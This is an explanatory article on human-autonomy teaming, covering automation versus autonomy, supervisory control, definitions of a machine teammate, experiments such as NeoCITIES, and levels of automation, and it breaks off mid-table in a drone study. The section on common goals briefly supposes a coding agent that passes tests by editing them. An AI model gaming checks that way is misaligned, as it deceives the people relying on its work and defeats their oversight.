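# Human-autonomy teaming: from dependence to interdependence between operators and autonomous agents

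## Operators, automation and autonomous agents

Human-autonomy teaming is the study and design of work that people share with machines that partly direct their own activity. A human-autonomy team has at least one person and at least one autonomous agent, each with a distinct role, and they rely on each other to reach a common goal. The subject grew out of human factors, the field that studies how people use machines, and much of its research comes from aviation, spaceflight and the military. Researchers now also apply it to cars, factories, healthcare and disaster response.

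In such a team, the operator is the person who works with, directs or supervises the machine during a task. Someone who only types in a destination or watches a screen is also an operator.

### A flood search with four drones

In a hypothetical case, a river has flooded a small town overnight, and people may be stranded on roofs and upper floors. One operator sits at a screen on dry ground, with four drones in the air. Each drone carries a camera and a detector, a program that scans the pictures on board and flags shapes that might be people. The detector can mistake a heap of wet clothes for a person or miss a child at a window. Pictures and instructions travel by radio, and the link sometimes drops.

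When a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, the response combined soldiers, police, search dogs and drones, according to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. People had to process the drones' data by hand after each flight. Using drones in groups is a newer idea. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of human factors research, lists search and rescue among the possible uses, since a group covers a large area more efficiently than a single machine.

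### From the thermostat to the drone

Automation is machinery that carries out functions its designers fixed in advance. A household thermostat is a simple example. It measures only the room's temperature, and its only response is to turn on the heating when the room falls below the set temperature.

An aircraft's autopilot does much harder work than a lift, and the pilot's life depends on its corrections, but it is still automation. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) compare using it to choosing a floor in a lift, because the pilot sets a heading and an altitude and can easily check the result. They expect the same pilot to recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, the pilot who flies alongside for protection. Nobody can specify a wingman's job as a heading and an altitude, because it depends on what happens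 during the mission.

The drone in that story is an autonomous agent, a machine or program that chooses its own actions, within limits, in situations that nobody fully specified in advance. The National Academies also emphasize the capacity to respond to situations that the designers neither programmed nor anticipated. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, tie the need for autonomy to uncertainty. Fairly simple automation is enough when the surroundings are fully predictable.

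The flood drones can be either automation or autonomous agents. If the operator loads a pattern of parallel tracks before take-off and a drone flies it from end to end, that is automation, however skilful the flying. The drone is an autonomous agent when the operator only marks a district on the map and the drone works out which streets to search first and when to go back for a second look.

A drone that follows a preloaded route but computes its own detour around a toppled crane is hard to classify as automated or autonomous. Its designer did not foresee the crane but did write the rule by which the drone scores possible detours. If that rule is simple enough, the same map and obstacle will always produce the same detour. An engineer who knows the rule sees automation, like an elaborate thermostat, while the operator sees a drone that seems to decide for itself to turn down a side street.

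Lyons and colleagues count the distinction between automation and autonomous agents among the key debates in the field. They accept that, because machines run on algorithms, the distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder". Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 definition that the National Academies quote, described automation as a machine doing what a person used to do, and added that what counts as automation would therefore change over time.

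Some of the confusion comes from combining two questions: how much of the work the machine does, and how independently it does it. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) takes up a proposal by Simmler and Frischknecht to treat these as separate axes. An autopilot in level flight does nearly all the flying but has almost no latitude in how to do it. The drone that picks its own streets has plenty of latitude, even if the operator still examines every picture.

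### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish two everyday meanings of it in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, as when the French call a person who can live alone *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region.

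A machine can be self-sufficient without being very self-directed, and vice versa. The early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, because the consequences of failure would have been so serious that it kept a sizeable team of engineers directing them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues place the two properties on a grid and identify a characteristic problem for each corner.

| Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Problem, in the terms of Bradshaw and colleagues | What it might look like in the flood search |
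|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Burden | The operator steers every drone by hand |
| Low | High | Over-trust | A drone with a poor detector strikes streets off the list unchecked |
| High | Low | Under-reliance | A drone able to search a district alone waits for approval at each corner |
| High | High | Not well understood | A drone searches well, but the operator cannot tell what it is doing or why |

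The last row matters most for later work in the field. Even when a designer gives a capable machine as much freedom as its abilities justify, the people around it still have to understand it well enough to work with it.

Both properties depend on the machine's task and setting. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for driverless cars. Some entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Such a car was semi-autonomous at best if the task was to drive the course, but fully autonomous if the task was to follow an empty road. Nearly any machine qualifies as autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that even a thermostat scores well on both properties, unless it is installed somewhere like outdoors in Antarctica. It is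 still not an autonomous agent, because its designers had already specified everything it would have to respond to.

So describing a drone only as "autonomous" gives very little information. The National Academies recommend asking two questions from Caldwell and Onken: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A flood drone might be free to choose its route without the operator but not to declare a building empty.

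### Supervisory control, in the loop and on the loop

One person cannot fly four aircraft by hand, so the operator uses supervisory control, which means setting goals, assigning tasks, watching whether the work proceeds normally, and stepping in when it does not. The National Academies find the term in a 1934 study by Roethlisberger and Dickson, who used it of human workers in a production team. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank applied the idea to underwater robots in 1978. Steering such robots by hand was tedious and error-prone, and, as Johnson and colleagues recount, the two researchers did not think anyone could yet build one that needed no person at all. Supervisory control was a compromise between manual control and full autonomy, and they introduced with it a scale of levels of automation that researchers still debate.

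The terms for how closely a person supervises each action are used inconsistently. In the strict sense, a human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete an action until a person has approved it or done part of it. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* gives a looser definition as the common one, in which the agent operates by itself and passes a case to a person when it recognises that the case is uncertain or beyond its abilities. Under this looser definition, the person handles only the hard cases rather than taking part in every decision.

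A human *on the loop* oversees a machine that acts without waiting for approval. The attraction, according to Abbass and colleagues, is that one person can oversee more machines by stating goals and receiving plans than by approving each step. The National Academies, however, reserve "on-the-loop control" for operations so fast or so numerous that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it occurs, though the person may be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves afterwards. A report that a weapon or vehicle has "a human on the loop" could mean either, so it is important to know which the writer intends.

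When the operator is in the loop in the strict sense, a drone whose detector flags a shape on a roof holds its position until the operator confirms or rejects the sighting. When the operator is on the loop, the drone drops down for a closer look and moves on, and the operator can call it back. If the radio link fails, the first drone hovers and drains its battery waiting for approval, while the second continues searching without supervision.

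### Taskwork and teamwork

Taskwork is work on the job itself, such as flying down a street, photographing roofs or running the detector. Teamwork coordinates the members who do the job. The National Academies take both terms from research on human teams, where teamwork includes knowing who is responsible for what, who depends on whom, and how information should flow between them. When one drone signals that its battery is low and the operator gives its remaining streets to another, that exchange is teamwork. It doesn't search any roofs, but without it two drones might cover the same street while another street is missed.

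In their analysis of Sheridan and Verplank's scheme, Johnson and colleagues class generating options, selecting one and starting the action as taskwork. They class asking for the options, approving the choice and reporting the result as teamwork, because even these small steps involve both parties.

Engineers have usually worked harder on taskwork than on teamwork. Bradshaw and colleagues complain that most research on autonomy has treated complete independence as the ultimate goal. They suggest that nothing could be more troublesome to a group doing fast-moving work than a colleague who performs tasks well alone but doesn't know how to coordinate with anyone. However, a machine does not have to imitate a person to do teamwork. Robin Murphy, in an analysis of the Surfside response reported by the National Academies, warns against expecting a dog or a drone to search the way a human would,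 from the same cues. Whether doing some teamwork makes a machine a teammate is a separate and more disputed question.

### How the subject got its name

During and just after the Second World War, researchers first tried to describe systematically what people and machines each do well, and to divide the work between them on that basis. They treated the machine as a substitute for a person.

*Making intelligent systems team players*, a NASA report by Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991), evaluated programs that help people manage faults in aerospace systems as they happen. One of its seven authors, David Woods of Ohio State University, contributed to the subject over the next two decades. According to Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Woods suggested in 1996 that more independent machines would force people to rethink who makes up the team. Christoffersen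 and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers have to build in from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability lets them redirect it fluently when they see a need. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, extended the list to ten. These works concerned how automation should behave around people, and a fairly simple machine could meet some of their demands.

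The term "human-autonomy teaming" came into use in the 2010s for work with machines that had more freedom to act. Rauffet cites papers from 2016 and 2018 for the now standard description of it as people and autonomous agents working interdependently towards a common goal. By 2021, Lyons and colleagues were describing a shift among researchers from "human-automation interaction" to "human-autonomy teaming".

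"Human-autonomy teaming" is easily confused with two related terms. "Human-machine teaming" is the broadest of the three, since almost anything can be a machine. "Human-AI teaming" refers to the technology inside the machine, while "human-autonomy teaming" refers to what the machine is free to do. An AI program that only gives advice need not be an autonomous agent, and a drone can choose its own route using hand-written rules that few people today would call AI. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of the terms, notes that labels in this area vary by the kind of technology and the closeness of the interaction, with "teaming" reserved for the closest.

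In practice the literatures have largely merged. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, observe that papers on human-AI teaming commonly take their definition from a review of human-autonomy teaming by O'Neill and colleagues, whose own definition derives from the psychology of human teams. The shared definition covers quite different teams. In one of the 53 experimental papers that Hughes and Habli sorted, a person and a face-recognition system admit staff to a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI take reconnaissance photographs from the air. A finding about one of these teams may not apply to the other.

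As of late 2026, autonomous agents also include programs with no body. AI agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, can take a goal in ordinary language, plan the steps, write and run code, and correct their own errors. Working alone or in large groups, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys uses of the label and finds it loose. OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently for a user, Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and tools, and people also apply the word to systems that merely call a tool. A chatbot that looks up the river level when asked is closer to the autopilot, but a program that is given a goal and works out the steps itself is an autonomous agent in the same sense as the drone that picks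 its own streets.

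## When a machine counts as a teammate

Under the usual definition, an autonomous agent is a teammate if it partly governs itself, has a distinct role, works interdependently with the people and shares their goal. Working on the same job as a person is therefore not enough. Some researchers add that the people must accept the agent as a member of the team.

### Competing definitions

The four usual conditions are those in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022). McNeese's *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* lists them as criteria that 76 studies met, and specifies that the agent must have a unique role and significant agency, meaning self-government. The criteria do not include what the people think of the agent.

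Rauffet sets a stricter standard. To be a teammate, an agent that can act independently in changing and uncertain situations must also be able to join people in highly interdependent work, which he considers a challenge that designers still face. He also describes a machine that belongs to no team but oversees one as a coach, for instance by monitoring the dialogue between two fighter pilots.

The longest definition comes from *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, the 2023 scoping review by Berretta and colleagues. They object that "autonomy" could refer to the machine, the person or the relationship between them, and that O'Neill's group focused too much on technology and too little on mutual support. Their definition adds complementary abilities, roles that adapt during the work, mutual communication, shared awareness of the situation, matching mental models of the task, and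 trust.

Several of these additions describe a team that is working well. Read literally, the definition implies that a crew that stops trusting its drone is no longer a team, which would make it impossible to study how distrust affects teams. The shorter criteria avoid this problem, but they are vague because they give no threshold for "significant" agency and no test for a shared goal.

### Five hard cases

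The conditions are easier to judge against particular cases. The cases below are a spell-checker, an aircraft's autopilot, a search dog, a coding agent that a programmer leaves running overnight, and one of the flood drones. The drone picks its own streets and marks roofs where it has seen someone. A rescue crew in a boat goes where the drone points, but resents its false alarms and would rather take directions from a person.

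| Case | Partly governs itself | Distinct role | Interdependent work | Common goal | Accepted as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | No | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Autopilot | No | Yes | Mostly one way | Only a setting | No |
| Search dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Overnight coding agent | Yes | Arguable | By handover | Arguable | Varies |
| Resented drone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |

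Self-government is the main criterion that separates teammates from tools. In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) count autonomous agents as full team members and automated ones as something less. The distinction is less clear for newer products. A writing assistant that decides for itself which paragraphs to restructure has more latitude than a drone on a preloaded route, though most people would still call the assistant an advanced spell-checker. Self-government might also include the ability to refuse. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey on autonomous weapons in which most respondents thought such robots should be able to refuse orders that broke certain rules of engagement.

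Having a distinct role is a poor test of whether a machine is a teammate. A spell-checker has a distinct role but isn't a teammate. Two players on the same side in *Rocket League*, a video game in which cars play football, are a team even though they may have no distinct roles, since both chase the ball and shoot. The coding agent's role is distinct mainly because the programmer is asleep, as she could have written the code herself.

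Interdependence comes in several types, and a weak enough definition would count almost any machine as a teammate. Hughes and Habli remark that a generous reader could find interdependence in a vehicle, an automatic light or a calculator. A pilot and an autopilot rely on each other, since one supplies the heading and the other holds it, but the autopilot does not adjust to how the pilot is coping. A coding agent may take instructions in the evening and hand over its work in the morning, with no exchange in between. It resembles a distant contractor if it guesses at an ambiguous instruction and carries on, but it is doing some teamwork if it finishes the clear parts and leaves a question about the rest.

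The common goal is the hardest condition to apply, even to search dogs. Handlers commonly train them with play, so a dog may be working for a ball while its handler is looking for survivors. The dog still counts as a teammate because getting the ball and finding the survivor require the same behaviour. The same standard suits machines, but whether a machine shares the goal then depends on its training and circumstances, and can change. For example, a coding agent that learned to make tests pass shares the programmer's goal of working code until it finds that it can pass them by editing the tests.

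### Whether acceptance belongs in the definition

The drone that its crew resents meets the first four conditions about as well as any machine can. If the crew's acceptance were a fifth condition, the drone would be only a tool, but it would become a teammate when a friendlier crew took over the boat, even though neither the machine nor the work had changed. That seems a good reason not to require acceptance.

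People can also respond socially to a machine that does not work as a teammate. Lyons and colleagues give the example of Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, which draws strong social responses although it has little autonomy and shares no work with people. Their model of "teammate-likeness" covers how far an operator perceives an agent as benevolent, communicative and interdependent, among other qualities. When researchers asked workers about technology the workers considered intelligent, about a third called it a teammate. In a later study, participants read invented descriptions of machines and felt more committed to those they perceived as interdependent, rich in communication and focused on the team. These studies are useful for measuring how people perceive machines, but those perceptions can be wrong.

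Lyons and colleagues argue that when people depend heavily on a highly autonomous machine, cooperation breaks down into constant checking and second-guessing unless they credit the machine with good intentions. If they are right, accepting the machine as a teammate helps the team work, but a group can still be a team without that acceptance. Requiring it would also disqualify many of the machines now in use. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to view AI as a subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful than working with another person.

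### The NeoCITIES experiment

Acceptance might instead result from working well, in which case the most successful teams should feel most like teams to their members. McNeese and colleagues found the reverse in an experiment with 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

The participants ran the emergency services of an imaginary city in a simulation called NeoCITIES. Each team had three roles: police, fire and hazardous materials. Players had to send the right vehicles to each incident, sometimes in the right order, before time ran out. Ten teams consisted of three people, ten of two people and an AI, ten of one person and two AIs, and ten of only AIs. Each team played five rounds of about five minutes.

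The AI learned the game by reinforcement learning, trying actions over 200,000 simulated rounds and receiving a reward for moving a vehicle closer to a suitable incident. It never trained with a person and did not take part in the chat that the human players could use.

The AI-only teams scored highest and the human-only teams lowest. Mixed teams with one AI and those with two did equally well, scoring about 17% below the AI-only teams and roughly twice as high as the human-only ones. But perceived team cognition, the players' own sense of how well the team shared an understanding of the task and of each other, was highest in the human-only teams. It averaged 74.8 out of 100 there, compared with 43.8 in teams with one AI and 43 in teams with two.

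McNeese and colleagues conclude that perceived team cognition did not predict performance, but this fits poorly with their regression. The players' ratings accounted for about 94% of the variation in team scores, and higher ratings of the team's interaction went with *lower* scores. However, the regression pools all 30 teams that had human members. Human-only teams gave higher ratings but scored lower than mixed teams, so the ratings may have predicted scores mainly because they indicated which teams included an AI. Testing whether a sense of shared understanding helps would require comparing teams with the same make-up.

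The questionnaire also put the AI at a disadvantage. One item asked whether teammates consistently showed effective listening skills, and an agent outside the chat could hardly score well on that. Feeling that a team shares an understanding is also not quite the same as accepting a member. Even so, people did well for 25 minutes, in a game that rewarded quick dispatching, alongside a machine with which they felt they shared little understanding, which counts against the idea that acceptance simply follows from success.

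Whether those groups were human-autonomy teams depends on the definition. They meet the criteria of O'Neill's group because the AI acted on its own, had its own role and worked for the same team score. The definition of Berretta and colleagues excludes them because it requires mutual communication. Lyons and colleagues also list communication among their five essential elements.

### What researchers study under the name

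Hughes and Habli found that most experiments do not use similar teams, which makes disagreements over definitions matter more. They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 on "human-AI teams" and close variants of the phrase, and found 552 records. They removed duplicates, papers on neighbouring topics, papers that used the phrase only for the combined performance of people and AI, and papers about building AI systems. Of the 57 experimental papers left, four involved no AI. The other 53 contained 54 studies.

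Hughes coded each study with a scheme that psychologists had developed for human teams. The two researchers then grouped studies that matched on four features: how members' tasks depend on each other, whether members can swap roles, who leads, and how information flows. The scheme also covers physical location and the team's lifespan, but they left these out of the grouping because they were hard to apply to a computer program. Five of the groups had at least three studies.

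| Cluster | Studies | Members | How they work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | The two take turns and one stays in charge, usually the person | Identifying dog breeds in photographs |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Different roles, shared leadership | Two people and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Back and forth, with one leader, because neither can easily do it all | A person and a drone searching for hostages |
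| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Same role, shared leadership | Scoring goals in *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Same role, shared leadership | Agreeing on answers in a quiz |

The other 12 studies fell outside these clusters, and eight of them matched no other study. The most common arrangement by far was one person working with one AI, in 34 papers. In 18 studies, the person's job was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation and make the final decision. The AI advised someone in 32 studies and managed someone in only two.

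Much of the evidence about "teams" therefore comes from situations similar to using a spell-checker. Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the AI in the assistant cluster is more than a tool, since the person could do the whole task alone. They calculate that requiring a teammate to be more than a tool and to have a role nobody else could fill would exclude 25 of the 54 studies (46%).

They warn against applying findings from one cluster to another. A lesson about sharing leadership in *Rocket League* has no obvious use for someone who receives a suggested label and decides whether to keep it. Staying within one field of application doesn't help much either, because the five papers on disaster response fall into four different patterns by Hughes's coding. The study most like the flood search, with one person and five drones, belongs to no cluster and was about teaching the drones how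 to move by demonstration.

This argument is based on structure, however, and Hughes and Habli did not test whether any particular finding fails to transfer. Some may transfer well. People might become wary of an AI after a run of bad mistakes whether it is labelling photographs or flying a drone. One person did the coding, which required judgement. NeoCITIES, for example, is listed among the teams whose members all communicate freely, although its AI never used the chat. That makes sense if vehicles moving on a shared map count as communication, but another coder could reasonably have disagreed. The search also omitted papers that used only the phrase "human-autonomy teaming", so the proportions may differ in research on drones and aircraft.

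### The case against the word

Some critics would drop "teammate" altogether. Their case rests on several separate premises, and a reader can accept one without the others.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that people would find robots untrustworthy and reject them as teammates because robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. To support the opposite view, Berretta and colleagues cite other work by Nass, which found that people tend to treat computers as social actors. The search dog also complicates Groom and Nass's argument, because rescuers count it as part of the team even though it does not share its handler's understanding of a collapsed building. NeoCITIES partly supports Groom and Nass's prediction, since players felt less shared understanding when an AI joined, but the mixed teams still outscored the human ones.

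The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to using the teammate metaphor to guide design. He argues that designers who set out to build a teammate end up imitating people, when they should be building powerful tools that exploit what computers do differently and leave people in control. McNeese and colleagues also recommend making use of the differences between people and AI instead of copying human teamwork with humanlike agents, but they still call the AI a teammate. Designers can therefore use the word without imitating people. It may still encourage imitation, since, as Hughes and Habli note, researchers who use definitions from human teams have to judge a machine by human characteristics.

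*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) summarises another criticism, that the language of collaboration obscures the human labour behind AI systems and gives machines credit that belongs to people. In the flood search, those people would include everyone who labelled pictures to train the detector to recognise stranded people. The criticism is fair, but calling the detector a tool would not fix the problem, because people who use that word forget those workers just as easily.

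Berretta and colleagues argue that calling an AI a teammate has a practical benefit, because employees who see it as one can become more accepting of it and more positive about working with it. That helps if the acceptance is warranted, but otherwise the label makes people more willing to rely on something they should be checking.

The most serious premise is Lyons and colleagues' claim that interdependence implies shared responsibility for accomplishing a task. This is harmless if it describes who does which part of the work, but misleading if it means that the machine can take some of the blame. Choudhuri and colleagues try to separate the two meanings. They use "co-worker" for a practical role, but insist that people can own a result, answer for it and repair a damaged relationship in ways that an AI may not. The 802 Microsoft employees they surveyed disagreed about whether AI should own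 outcomes at all.

Suppose a drone marks a street as clear, and rescuers later find a body in an attic there. Investigators can question the operator, the agency that decided how much checking the drone needed, and the company that trained the detector. If they report that the team missed the attic, they will have to specify which people they mean.

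## Levels of automation and the division of work

Function allocation is the decision about which functions go to the human and which to the machine. If a team misses a body in an attic, for example, investigators have to ask whose job it was to look there. Designers can set the allocation before the work starts, or the team can change it along the way. Researchers have offered designers two main aids: a 1951 list of what humans and machines each do better, and later scales for how much of a function the machine performs.

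### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained two short lists. According to the lists, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from cases to general rules, and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it completely. The lists later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

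To use Fitts's lists of what people and machines do better, a designer breaks a job into functions and gives each one to the side that does it better. In the flood search, the drones would fly and take pictures, and the operator would recognise the people in them. But the entries go out of date. The drones' detector recognises patterns, which Fitts assigned to people, and it scans every frame from four cameras without tiring, though it makes mistakes.

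A deeper problem is that handing over a function changes the work that remains. Once the detector does the recognising, the operator must check it, a new job that appears on neither list. Johnson and colleagues use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person in one function without changing anything else. They prefer an "Un-Fitts List", which sets out how people and machines can strengthen each other's abilities and make up for each other's limits.

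### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

Fitts's lists assign each function wholly to either the person or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale allows the two to share a decision. The table gives the short version of the scale that most later writers use, with an added column for what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
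|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
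| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

The original table ran to three pages. According to Johnson and colleagues, it had separate columns for the human's and the computer's functions, with arrows between them, while the short version describes only the computer. The original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". In the flood search, one such step would be deciding whether a drone should drop down for a closer look at a roof. Later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and missions, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken them more seriously than expected.

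### A separate level for each function

A machine can do nearly all of one function and almost none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set the level of automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They modelled these functions on the stages by which people process information. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still uses the four functions as the basis for the classes in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024.

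For the flood drones, one reasonable set of levels would look like this.

| Function | What it involves | Level | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Aiming cameras and recording pictures | High | The drones choose where to look |
| Analysing information | Finding shapes that may be people | High | The detector scans every frame, and the operator sees only what it flags |
| Deciding | Choosing whether to send a boat | Middle (4) | A program suggests a boat, and the operator chooses |
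| Acting | Giving the boat crew a location | Low | The operator calls the crew by radio |

Suppose the agency now wants to move the decision from level 4, where the machine suggests an action, to level 6, where it acts unless the operator vetoes it. Changing the third row in this way also requires changing the fourth, because a program that sends boats by itself must be able to contact the crews.

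The larger effect is on the cases that nobody has time to check. Say the drones flag 60 shapes in an hour, and the program suggests a boat for each. The operator, who is also talking to the crews, has time to check 45. One suggestion in five is wrong because the shape is a heap of clothes or a tarpaulin. At level 4, the 15 unchecked shapes wait, and about 12 of them are people. At level 6, all 15 get a boat, and about three boats make a wasted trip. If the town has plenty of boats, level 6 is clearly better.

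Suppose the program instead suggests removing a building from the search list as empty. With the same workload and error rate, level 6 would drop about three occupied buildings from the search without anyone having looked at the pictures. The right level for a decision therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake, and two decisions in the same search can need different levels.

A veto is also useful only if the operator is watching. Johnson and colleagues point out that the fuller 1978 description of this kind of level has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but lists no function for stopping. The description also leaves out the monitoring that the person must do meanwhile. The program cannot determine from silence alone whether the operator agrees, is busy with a crew, or never received the message.

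### The six driving levels

The most familiar scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted, and takeovers can fail. A level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within its conditions, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. At level 5 the car can drive anywhere a person could.

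SAE's levels of driving automation depend on who is responsible as well as on what the machine can do. Two cars with the same steering and speed control can have different levels if one manufacturer requires the driver to keep watching and the other does not. Baker and Phillips (2025) also observe in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* that SAE's summary chart covers only steering and speed and does not use the word "autonomy".

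The level of automation does not determine how hard the person has to work. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task demands. In some studies, partly automated driving left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while in others their workload was similar to that of manual driving.

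### Who can change the allocation

Under fixed allocation, the designer decides which functions to automate and at what level, and these choices do not change during the work. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, attributes many of automation's unexpected losses in efficiency, performance and safety to fixed allocation. Under dynamic allocation, functions move between human and machine during the work. Its other names include adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy and adaptive automation.

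Systems differ in whether the operator, the machine or both can move a function from one to the other. If only the operator can move it, engineers usually call the automation adaptable. If the machine can move it by itself, for instance when it detects signs that the operator is overloaded, they call it adaptive. In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either can start the change.

EASA distinguishes the allocation *scheme*, the full set of tasks that the AI could ever perform, from the allocation *pattern*, the set it has at a given moment. For example, an AI that manages altitude might handle only speed during the cruise but add flaps and thrust during the climb, which changes the pattern but not the scheme. EASA also requires that each task belong to either the person or the AI at any one time, never both.

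EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. The authority to change who does which task can matter more than the level of automation of any one function. Suppose the flood drones are only allowed to suggest which boats to send, but can take over a district when the operator has been silent for two minutes. An operator who misses the notice of a takeover may search the same streets again, and one who doesn't notice that a drone has handed the streets back may assume it is still searching them.

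### Forms of cooperation

In 1998, Patrick Millot and Marie-Pierre Lemoine distinguished vertical from horizontal cooperation between team members. In vertical cooperation, one member is responsible for the whole task and calls on the other for help or advice. In horizontal cooperation, the two have the same rank and divide tasks between them, and the division can change as they work.

Kjeld Schmidt, who studied cooperative work, proposed a classification in 1991 based on why team members need each other. Cooperation is *augmentative* when they have similar abilities but there is too much work for one, as when four identical drones divide up the streets. It is *debative* when they work on the same problem separately and compare answers, as when the operator and the detector both judge a blurred shape on a roof. It is *integrative* when each contributes something different, as when the drone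 finds a lit upper window and the operator knows that the building is a care home whose residents cannot climb stairs.

The same level of automation can involve different forms of cooperation. At level 4, cooperation is debative if the operator examines the picture before seeing the detector's suggestion. If the operator sees the suggestion first and only looks for a reason to reject it, the level is still 4, but the second opinion is much less useful.

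### What more automation gains and costs

The best-known evidence on the effects of raising the level of automation is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if the machine did more of the work within a function, or if it took over a later function, such as deciding as well as analysing.

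Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated how closely each ranking followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
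| Performance when the operator took over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. More automation tended to improve routine work, but it reduced operators' situation awareness and made them worse at recovering from a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The evidence on awareness was uneven, with five experiments showing a loss, four no effect and two a gain. Workload tended to fall with more automation, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance, and workload rose strongly in two experiments.

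The researchers emphasised the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed it, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people should keep some part in deciding and acting wherever recovery from failure matters. That may be sound advice, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is uncertain. The researchers also found little support for the popular rule that a medium level of automation is best, since each increase seemed to add some risk.

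Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. In a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning consider the choice of studies reasonable but doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They hold that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from small experiments. They would rather derive design principles from what happens in complex settings.

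A later experiment also paired one person with four drones, as in the flood search. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, analysed results from 41 people who each completed four simulated five-minute military missions. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers, and the participant had to make sure each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, neutral or enemy. At the end, the participant chose a route with no enemies for a convoy. The drones missed two targets in each mission, and they also mislabelled two in the three conditions where they offered labels.

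| Condition | Level | How a target got its label | Targets correctly identified | Workload (0–100) | Wrong routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | The person chose it | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 4 | The drone suggested it, and the person chose | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
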